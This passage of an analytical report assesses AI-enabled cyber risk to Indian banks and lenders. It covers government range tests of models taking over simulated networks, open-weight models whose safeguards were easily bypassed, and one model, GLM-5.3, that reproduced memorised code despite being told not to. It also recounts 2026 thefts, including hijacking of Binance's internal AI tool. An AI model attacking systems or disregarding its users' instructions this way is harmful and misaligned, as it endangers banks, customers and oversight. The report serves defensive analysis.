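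The institutions also have a reason to be honest, because the RBI inspects them and receives their incident reports, so it could catch a bank in an outright falsehood. But the evidence the RBI cites in the box for the low risk ratings, the small amount of disruption in 2025-26, also comes from the institutions' survey answers. One consultant complained in VCCircle that banks had been slow to carry out existing directives. This is only one person's opinion, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the June reference to "robust practices".

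The choice of respondents probably also makes banks look better prepared. The RBI described them as major institutions, and their number, 33, matches its count of India's public and private sector banks in March 2024. If those are the banks it surveyed, they held about 93 per cent of the assets of scheduled commercial banks, excluding regional rural banks, which is good coverage for judging a threat to the whole financial system.

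The June survey poorly covers the places where a customer might keep money. India had nearly 2,000 insured banks in March 2024, including 1,472 urban co-operative banks. Co-operative and regional rural banks together held about 13 per cent of insured deposits. Many of them are the kind of institution where the 2025 survey found little or no AI, and they are the least able to afford specialist staff. Criminals can use AI against a small bank even if the bank uses none itself. The June survey also left out every NBFC below the Upper Layer.

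## Tests of what AI can do for attackers and defenders

Banks were giving an opinion when they ranked AI first among their cyber risks. Testers have measured the danger more directly by having a model attack a target and counting how often it breaks in. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, where the model must exploit a single weakness to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is harder because the model must take over a whole simulated network in a long series of steps. Other tests use real software with known flaws and check whether the model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

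Scores depend partly on how much the tester spends, because a model usually gets further when it can use more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The main independent results on Anthropic's Mythos come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The institute is a British government body that tests frontier models before and after release. Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

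The institute also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defences and about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

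The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview performed even better. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that the earlier version had failed to complete. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. A later review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap between the two models was larger than it had appeared. Some of the early comparisons had used the older version of Mythos, and on several tests both models scored too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. The newer version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

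The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The exact pace is uncertain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute needed harder tests.

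The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the route in that the institute planted there. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

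| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Solving Zero Energy cost a median of about $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

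The institute got these results after switching off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords. In effect, Zero Energy tested what an intruder can do after getting a foothold, which makes it quite relevant to the RBI's advice to "assume breach".

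The more serious gap is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding, so the test cannot show whether defenders would have noticed the models. On the earlier ranges, too, models were not penalised for setting off alerts. A bank's security team might cut off an intruder that set off alerts well before the last step. But according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

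Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. This makes it easier to search but gives an attacker fewer ways in. A large Indian bank has branches, cash machines, a core banking system, a connection to UPI and links to dozens of suppliers. No published test has set a model to attack a similar network.

These tests also leave out the theft itself. Someone who controls a bank's network still has to create payments that pass its checks, send the money through mule accounts and turn it into something the banks cannot freeze. These steps take recruits, accounts and timing, and AI may help with them much less than with the break-in. An attacker who only wants to steal data or shut down a service can skip them, so the test results are more relevant to those attacks than to stealing money.

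### Who may use Mythos

Organisations must register to use the Anthropic and OpenAI models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

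By early June, Anthropic had given selected companies in India access to Mythos, but that month the United States placed export controls on a newer model, Mythos 5, and its sister model, Fable 5. The controls required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' use of the models, and it suspended access to both. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). It isn't clear whether or when Indian companies regained access, and no Indian bank appears to have said publicly that it uses Mythos.

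Outlook Business reported that in June banks were considering whether advanced AI tools would comply with India's data localisation rules, which require certain data to stay in the country. Some in the industry also worried about exposing the internal design of their systems. A model that searches a bank's code for flaws has to read the code, and its report would be useful to an attacker.

Indian banks still benefit indirectly from other people's access. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, Indian banks can install the fix too. But programs written specially for Indian banks and payment firms don't get this benefit unless their makers can use a comparable model. The export controls also showed that a foreign government can interrupt access to such models at short notice. No contract with a vendor can fully remove this form of third-party dependence.

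### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Restrictions on Mythos work only until a similar model is available without them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor them or take the model back.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses an index that combines results from many cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading closed models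 had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Other estimates are similar. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was four months on narrow tasks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and seven months on simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with Opus 4.6.

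Open-weight models seem to be further behind the frontier on the hardest cyber work than in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in general ability at 93 days in early December. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on writing exploits for real flaws. In 41 attempts, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 out of 41.

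Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon narrowed the gap. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), although neither model finished the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, a lag of about five months. Anyone could therefore download a model with this level of skill roughly seven months after the announcement of Mythos alarmed India's finance ministry.

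The restrictions therefore give a bank about half a year. In that time software makers have to find the flaws and write the fixes, and the bank has to install them. The plans that the RBI demanded from banks by the end of June 2026 should be judged against that timetable. If a bank gave itself nine months to speed up its patching, it would finish in March 2027, about four months after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was gloomier, arguing that such skills can no longer be kept from criminals. That may be right in the long run, but the 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing suggest that even a short delay is useful.

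Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's figures: GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the writing of exploits. On ExploitGym, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, or about 12 per cent, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A bank that read only the CyberGym score would get an exaggerated idea of the model's abilities.

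The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 more realistically, in 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and refused none, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorised in training had contributed to the answer. The model might do worse on a bank's private software, which it has never seen, though banks also use plenty of open-source code.

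GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with Irregular's. The safety non-profit SaferAI had also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

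Open weights could help Indian banks too. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so its code need not leave the country and no foreign government can switch the model off. But the model would be weaker than Mythos, and the bank would have to watch it closely. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway.

### Who gains more

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". It admits that the industry had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate all exploits and had settled for making them very expensive. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and if AI can find the ones that an attacker would find, the program's maker can remove them first. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months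 of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

Defenders have other advantages. They can scan their code before anyone else sees it, and they can search for flaws without having to avoid detection. They also know which of their systems matter and how those systems connect, which an intruder has to work out.

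But an attacker needs only one flaw and doesn't care what else breaks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported. A criminal can let an AI agent keep trying attacks and ignore the failures. A bank that gave an agent the same freedom to change its live payment system might cause the outage it was trying to prevent. The bank's systems may also have old flaws. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could now uncover.

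Mozilla's results are impressive, but it is unusually well placed because it owns its code, employs people who know it well, and can send updates directly to its users. Most banks have to wait for suppliers to fix much of the software they run. A small change to a core banking system that has gathered connections over decades can disrupt interest calculations or stop card payments, so banks test each patch first and often wait for a quiet weekend to install it. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* similarly argues that, for software in general, AI can find and fix flaws quickly enough, and deploying the fixes is the hard part.

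Any delay in installing a patch gives attackers time to work back from it to the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built 8 working exploits by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, it built 8 complete attacks that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. The model failed with more than half of the patches, but a criminal can use whichever attacks work.

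AI can leave a bank more exposed even if it speeds up both attackers and defenders. As a hypothetical example, suppose a software maker publishes a patch, attackers need 20 days to turn it into an exploit, and a bank needs 30 days to test and install it. The bank is open to attack for the last 10 of those 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the bank's to 15, the bank is open to attack for 14 days.

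| Invented case | Days until an exploit exists | Days until the bank has patched | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| AI speeds up both sides | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| The bank patches faster still | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The bank has halved its patching time, saving 15 days, but its exposure has risen from 10 days to 14 because the attackers saved 19. It would have to patch within 11 days to get back to the 10 days of exposure it had before AI. If it can patch in 5, its exposure falls to 4 days. The attackers can save at most one more day, while each further day the bank saves cuts its exposure by a day.

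The arithmetic leaves out the number of patches. Martin noted that software makers have been issuing them at record rates since the summer, but said attacks had not risen comparably by September. If twice as many patches arrive and the bank takes just as long to apply each one, it has twice as many unpatched flaws at any time. It may well take longer, because the same staff have to test them all. A large number of fixes like Mozilla's therefore makes software safer in the end but gives banks more work in the meantime.

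Attackers can sometimes start exploiting a flaw before a bank can fix it, because the makers of open-source software often publish a correction in their code days or weeks before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee describes how Epoch AI tested this gap with GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A web page made by the model could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the researchers worked offline in a closed environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Even a bank that installed every Firefox update as soon as it was released would have been vulnerable during the gap.

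After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A bank can expose fewer systems without waiting for a supplier, and doing so helps against flaws that have no patch yet. Patching in hours would remove the exposure in the invented example, but few banks could safely do it on a core banking system. AI might help by writing and running the checks that show whether a patch has broken anything. No bank appears to have published figures on how much time this saves.

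## Attacks on banks and lenders in 2026

In the seven weeks after the RBI released its September bulletin, thieves took money from at least five Indian lenders and payment firms. The money reached other people's bank accounts, a step that laboratory tests leave out. These attacks are weaker evidence about AI than the tests, because nobody outside could watch which tools the attackers used.

Reports of AI use in attacks on banks and lenders often mix claims of different strength. AI use is confirmed when a victim or investigator ties an AI tool to a particular break-in and explains how it was used. If an agency says criminals are using AI but doesn't identify the targets, it is making an official assertion. When a newspaper mentions a theft in the same article as an AI warning, readers may infer a connection that nobody has established.

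### The thefts from Indian lenders

A non-bank lender usually keeps the money for its loans in a bank account. When it approves a loan, its software sends the bank a payment instruction through an API, along with a secret credential showing that the instruction comes from the lender. The bank checks the credential and pays. An attacker who steals the credential, or takes over the software that holds it, can send instructions that look genuine to the bank. The money belongs to the lender, so no customer notices a strange payment and complains.

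Hackers used this route against two Mumbai lenders on 8 and 9 October. According to a police complaint cited in a Reuters report carried by VCCircle, they had compromised the link the lenders used to send loan payments to ICICI Bank. They took about $2 million in more than 700 instant transfers, an average of less than $3,000 each. A person familiar with regulators' thinking told Reuters that hackers regard smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their suppliers as "softer targets".

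| Victim | Date of theft | Loss | Transfers | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VK Venture, a payment firm | 1 or 2 October | ₹19.8 million | 57 | Police case |
| Two Mumbai non-bank lenders | 8–9 October | About $2 million | More than 700 | Police complaint seen by Reuters |
| Spandana Sphoorty, a microfinance lender | 1 November | ₹78 million | Not published; 82 receiving accounts | Regulatory filing |
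| Niyogin Fintech, a non-bank lender | 9 and 12 November | ₹52.3 million | 21 | Police complaint |

VK Venture provides cash withdrawals and other services through about 500,000 retailers. Assainar reports in *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* that thieves took money from its Yes Bank account over 94 minutes, apparently without valid login details or a one-time password. Staff noticed only because the retailers' daily settlements had stopped going through. The police were still trying to find out how the thieves got in.

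Spandana lost ₹7.8 crore on a Sunday. It asked its bank to reverse the transfers and freeze the receiving accounts, and it is claiming on its insurance, according to Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* (2026). The 82 accounts received about ₹950,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary microfinance loan, so a system that compared payouts with the lender's usual loan sizes might have stopped some of the transfers.

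Niyogin's staff approved the fraudulent payments. The attackers created 21 payments that matched no actual loans on the company's portal at AU Small Finance Bank, among about 300 other transactions. According to the police complaint described in Apraj's *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network*, one executive passed a one-time password to an assistant manager, who entered it without properly checking the payments. The money went to accounts at nine banks. Niyogin discovered the loss when it reconciled its records on 25 November, almost two weeks after the second batch. The company had firewalls, antivirus software, regular security tests and certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard.

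In a second report, *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud*, Assainar describes how criminals allegedly used a technical flaw at a digital-payments bank to take ₹15.6 million from 215 customers' accounts in 523 transactions. The bank refunded the customers but could freeze only about ₹1.8 million.

Other incidents that autumn involved data, and no theft of money was reported. State Bank of India found 3,897 customer records in a suspected leak on the dark web and had not yet identified the weakness responsible. AU Small Finance Bank began investigating a possible leak after a hacker group claimed to have breached its systems, according to IANS's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026). The data concerned vehicle-loan customers and was on a platform hosted by the American software company Salesforce, so this may be a case of third-party dependence.

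As reported, none of the complaints or filings about the five thefts mentions AI. The speed of the transfers isn't evidence of AI either. In the VK Venture theft, the thieves made a payment about every 100 seconds, which an ordinary script could do easily and a person with a prepared list could nearly match. If AI helped, it was more likely earlier, when the thieves were finding a way in and gaining control of the payment system.

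### The warnings from I4C and CERT-In

CERT-In first warned on 9 October, the second day of the Mumbai thefts, that hackers were stealing API credentials to move money out of lenders' own systems. It said the hackers were possibly using AI-assisted tools.

By 4 November it was more definite. That day the press reported a joint advisory from CERT-In and the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), which is part of the home ministry. The agencies said that criminals were using AI agents against banks, NBFCs and fintech firms, and that this made it possible to break in at "machine speed". Ranjan (2026), in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, sets out the pattern they described:

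- The attackers get in through unpatched software or badly configured servers that face the internet, sometimes including the systems that take customer complaints.
- They find the system that pays out funds, or the API that carries its instructions, and order transfers.
- The money goes to mule accounts at several banks, and the criminals withdraw it or move it on through IMPS and NEFT, two Indian systems for transfers between banks.
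- They delete records to make the investigation harder.

The agencies said they were finding "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions in individual cases (a crore is ten million rupees), but gave no total, number of victims or names. The losses at Spandana and Niyogin are of that size, and the methods look similar, but the agencies have not publicly linked either theft to AI agents.

Also on 4 November, CERT-In updated its October warning with more technical detail and named the campaign Crafty Falcon. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026), CERT-In had found several publicly available AI tools in use against the affected organisations. One of them, PentAGI, is a set of AI agents built for penetration testing. Such a tool can write an attack script, check how the target responds, and rewrite the script. CERT-In said the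 tools could carry out a whole attack without human direction.

The attackers often started from test systems that firms had left open to the internet. These systems shared passwords or network connections with the live ones, so an intruder could move into the live systems. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that attackers altered mobile apps, hid their traffic by routing it through trusted outside services, and tested compromised systems with small payments before attempting large ones. They preferred weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching.

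CERT-In also reported successful attacks on firms that had received its earlier, restricted warnings and taken corrective action. Attackers had deliberately returned to some firms, including those that had fixed only part of the problem.

This is the best evidence that criminals are using AI against Indian financial firms. CERT-In receives incident reports from the victims and can examine their systems, and it named particular tools, which suggests that it found traces of them. It also went from saying "possibly" to making a definite statement within four weeks, which suggests that it had new evidence. Neither agency appears to have published that evidence, so it is hard to tell whether the tools ran entire thefts or only scanned for open servers, or how many of the incidents involved them.

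A later CERT-In notice, published on its *Advisories* web page on 20 November, described similar payment frauds at organisations outside finance, including firms that support government-linked payments. The attackers had altered the business records or approval relationships behind a payment, then let the normal process pay it. CERT-In did not attribute these frauds to AI. It listed AI-driven intrusions under a different heading and said it had found them in "separate threat-hunting activities". The notice doesn't contradict the Crafty Falcon warning, which concerned other victims, but it suggests that criminals can steal in much the same way without AI, or at least without leaving signs of it.

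Some press coverage went further than the agencies. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) had "AI Cyber Gang" in its full headline, although CERT-In had named a campaign and, as far as the coverage shows, had not identified a gang. IANS ended its article on Crafty Falcon by listing State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana as recent victims of cyberattacks. Two of those incidents were suspected data leaks, and nobody has said publicly that AI was involved in any of the three, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that AI agents had attacked them all.

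### What the agencies told firms to do

Most of the measures that I4C and CERT-In recommended would work equally well against a human thief. webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026) gives the fullest list. The agencies advised firms to keep a complete inventory of their payment APIs and switch off old, unused and test ones. They also advised firms to limit each transaction and each day's total, verify recipients' names and accounts, and watch for payments at unusual speed or with unfamiliar descriptions. Banks were told to look for failed attempts to use an NBFC's credentials from unapproved internet addresses.

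The agencies also wanted firms to block any payout that had not passed all the earlier checks, such as identity verification and loan approval. This might have prevented the Niyogin theft, because the 21 payments did not correspond to any loans. A limit on total daily payouts would have been more useful at VK Venture, where the transfers averaged about ₹350,000 and might each have looked normal.

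Only one measure on the list is specifically about fast, automated attackers. Under it, firms should run authorised exercises that simulate attacks at machine speed, and measure how quickly their security staff and payment controls respond. A bank could then compare its results with the 94 minutes at VK Venture. The agencies also referred firms to a blueprint that CERT-In published in May on reducing exposure to AI-assisted attacks.

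### The Binance theft

On about 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. It was the largest theft of the autumn, though it took place outside India and the banking sector. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) describes it as the biggest cryptocurrency heist in history and says the hackers took the money within minutes.

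The hackers spent months preparing the theft from Binance. Binance said they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). These methods helped them reach the devices of the engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Binance said it had replaced 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October.

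To be useful to employees, a company's internal AI tool may need to read internal documents, search code or run commands on company systems. An intruder who gains control of the tool can do whatever it has permission to do, and this activity may look like normal work. The RBI's April advice to treat AI agents as privileged users addresses this kind of risk.

The other steps that Binance described did not require AI. Criminals were staging fake interviews and tampering with software long before language models existed. The hackers may also have used their own AI, for instance to write messages to the engineers, but Binance's account gives no clear sign of that.

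The involvement of Binance's AI tool is therefore better established than the use of AI in any of the Indian thefts, though it rests on Binance's account of its own failure. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, and said the thieves were converting the assets mainly into Ethereum, another cryptocurrency (Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). In its reported statements on who was responsible, the FBI did not address AI.

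*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers then made thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions to hide where the money came from. A conventional program can do this, so the phrase is not evidence of AI.

### Impersonation with a deepfake

Criminals can also use AI to deceive the person who makes a payment. In one Indian case, a senior citizen lost ₹28.2 million after falling for a deepfake (AI-made fake) video of a government minister. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* links to the newspaper's report of the loss. The report's headline calls the video a deepfake without attributing this to the police or a technical examination, so the use of AI is best treated as a press claim. The claim is plausible because a minister can say whether a recording is genuine, and experts can examine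 the file.

I4C has warned of a surge in AI deepfake fraud against India's digital financial systems. It said criminals were making fake videos and identities to get past facial recognition, video identity checks and account recovery procedures (Telecomlive's *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*). A criminal who passed such a check could take over someone's account or open a new mule account.

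Victims of a fake video often make the payment themselves, using their own phone and password, so securing a lender's API would not protect them. The bank would have to notice that the payment was unusual for that customer, or persuade the customer to stop.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Published cases are not enough to work out what share of attacks use AI, because they provide neither the number of attacks that used it nor the total number of attacks.

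Many victims have good reasons not to disclose attacks. A theft can frighten customers and prompt questions from the RBI, and admitting a weakness may attract more attackers. Spandana disclosed its loss in a regulatory filing, while the cases of the two Mumbai lenders became known because Reuters saw a police complaint. Its report does not name them. CERT-In also receives reports that the public never sees. EconoTimes' *Indian Banks’ Cyber Claims Estimated Above ₹150 Crore* (2026) cites an estimate that cyber-insurance claims at Indian banks exceeded ₹1.5 billion in the financial year up to early November. That figure excludes uninsured losses and does not show how many of the attacks used AI.

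AI also leaves few traces. A script looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and a model that runs on the criminal's own computer leaves no records with an AI company. Investigators may find signs of a particular tool in a victim's logs, if the firm kept logs and the attacker didn't delete them. The RBI's June survey found that forensic preparedness was weak.

Phishing is also hard to classify. Sanjay Bahl, the head of CERT-In, said in October 2025 that attentive people used to be able to recognise a phishing email, but that AI was making the attempts more targeted (Rediff's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks* (2025)). AI removes the clumsy wording that was also a clue to who or what had written the message.

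The press also prefers dramatic cases. The Binance theft was more than 3,000 times as large as the Mumbai one and received far more coverage. This preference can greatly distort how often attacks appear to use AI. In an invented example, criminals carry out 1,000 attacks and use AI in 100 of them. If the press reports half the AI attacks but only 5 per cent of the others, the public hears of 50 AI attacks and 45 others. AI then seems to be involved in more than half of all attacks, when the true share is a tenth.

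The error can also go the other way. If investigators recognise AI in only one in five of the cases where criminals used it, 10 of those 95 published attacks will be labelled as involving AI. That is close to the true share, but only because two large errors cancel out. Nobody knows the real figures for India, so nobody can say whether published cases exaggerate or understate the use of AI.

### What the attacks add to the bulletin's warning

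The attacks support the RBI's reported description of AI as a tool for attackers, mainly because of what CERT-In found. They also suggest that the danger extends well beyond banks, since the five thefts hit non-bank lenders and payment firms. The money left through those firms' connections to banks. Even a well-defended bank can pay out stolen money if criminals control a partner's system and the bank trusts the instructions it receives from it.

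In April, the government was alarmed about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public, but anyone can obtain the tools that CERT-In named in November. Those tools need a language model to direct them, and the coverage of the advisory does not identify which models the attackers used, so a frontier model may have played some part. Still, the campaign doesn't appear to have depended on access to Mythos, and restricting such models may do little to prevent thefts through exposed test systems and shared passwords.

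Malhotra had said in August that attackers would target the AI that banks use for defence, but the AI tool at Binance was useful to thieves without being part of the defences. Banks that give AI assistants to their staff face a similar risk, even if they don't use AI for payments or fraud detection.

It is unclear whether AI made much difference to the Indian thefts. It may have allowed criminals to attack many more firms at once, which would explain why so many incidents came within a few weeks. But a single capable group might have produced the same cluster without AI by exploiting one common weakness at lender after lender. CERT-In is best placed to tell which explanation is right. Without naming any victim, it could publish how many of the incidents it analysed contained traces of the AI tools and at which stage of the attack they appeared.

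## How AI defences perform in use

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a criminal used AI, but a bank can measure how well its own detectors work. It records every payment they score and later hears from many of the customers they fail to protect. Little of this data is public in India. MuleHunter.ai is the best-documented defence, and even its figures come from the officials who promote it.

### From payment to alert

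For each payment, a transaction monitor reads the amount, the time, the two accounts and usually the device and internet address the customer used. It then calculates figures from the accounts' history, such as how many people have paid in during the past hour or how much of the incoming money leaves within ten minutes. If an account lies idle for months, then receives money from 30 strangers and passes nearly all of it on, it is probably a mule account, though each payment may look ordinary.

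The model compares these figures with patterns it learned from past cases that people had labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. It then gives the payment a score, often an estimated probability of fraud. The labels are imperfect because victims may take weeks to complain and some never do, so the model gets better at finding the kinds of fraud that people notice.

A bank can set one or more thresholds, and a payment that scores above one triggers an alert or some other action. K. Satyanarayana Raju, head of the new Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, described an arrangement with several thresholds to Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*. A low-risk payment would go through at once and a medium-risk one after a delay. The bank would check a high-risk payment further and might ask the recipient for documents. Each bank would set its own risk tolerance under a board-approved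 policy, so two banks could treat the same score differently.

The payments body NPCI offers all banks an AI monitor that can raise alerts and decline payments, according to a finance ministry reply to parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). Declining a fraudulent payment prevents the loss without anyone having to act on an alert before the money has gone.

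Once money reaches a suspected mule account, the bank that holds the account can still stop it from moving on by placing a "debit hold". The RBI issued binding directions on these holds on 27 November 2026, after the Supreme Court ordered it in August to adopt a standard procedure. The directions cover six categories of bank and take effect on 1 July 2027, though a bank may start earlier, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The version for payments banks is aimed at "highly suspicious" transactions and accounts, according to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

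The RBI's September draft would have let a bank hold the suspect amount immediately and given the customer 20 days to explain it, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the bank would have had to decide within 10 days of receiving an explanation, or within 30 days of starting the hold if none came, and that the hold would have ended after 60 days unless the police or another authority directed otherwise. The RBI modified the draft after public comment, so the final limits may differ.

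The draft applied to payments of ₹1,000 or more that a monitoring system, with or without AI, had flagged. Criminals could try to stay below that amount, but moving the ₹78 million that thieves took from Spandana would then require about 78,000 payments of ₹999, and a burst of that size is easy to detect.

### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is so rare that even a good detector mostly flags legitimate payments. In an invented example, a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. Each day it therefore catches 90 frauds and flags about 10,000 legitimate payments, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alerts point to actual fraud.

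| Invented detector | Frauds caught | False alarms | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |
| Catches 90%, false alarm rate 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, false alarm rate 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 6% |
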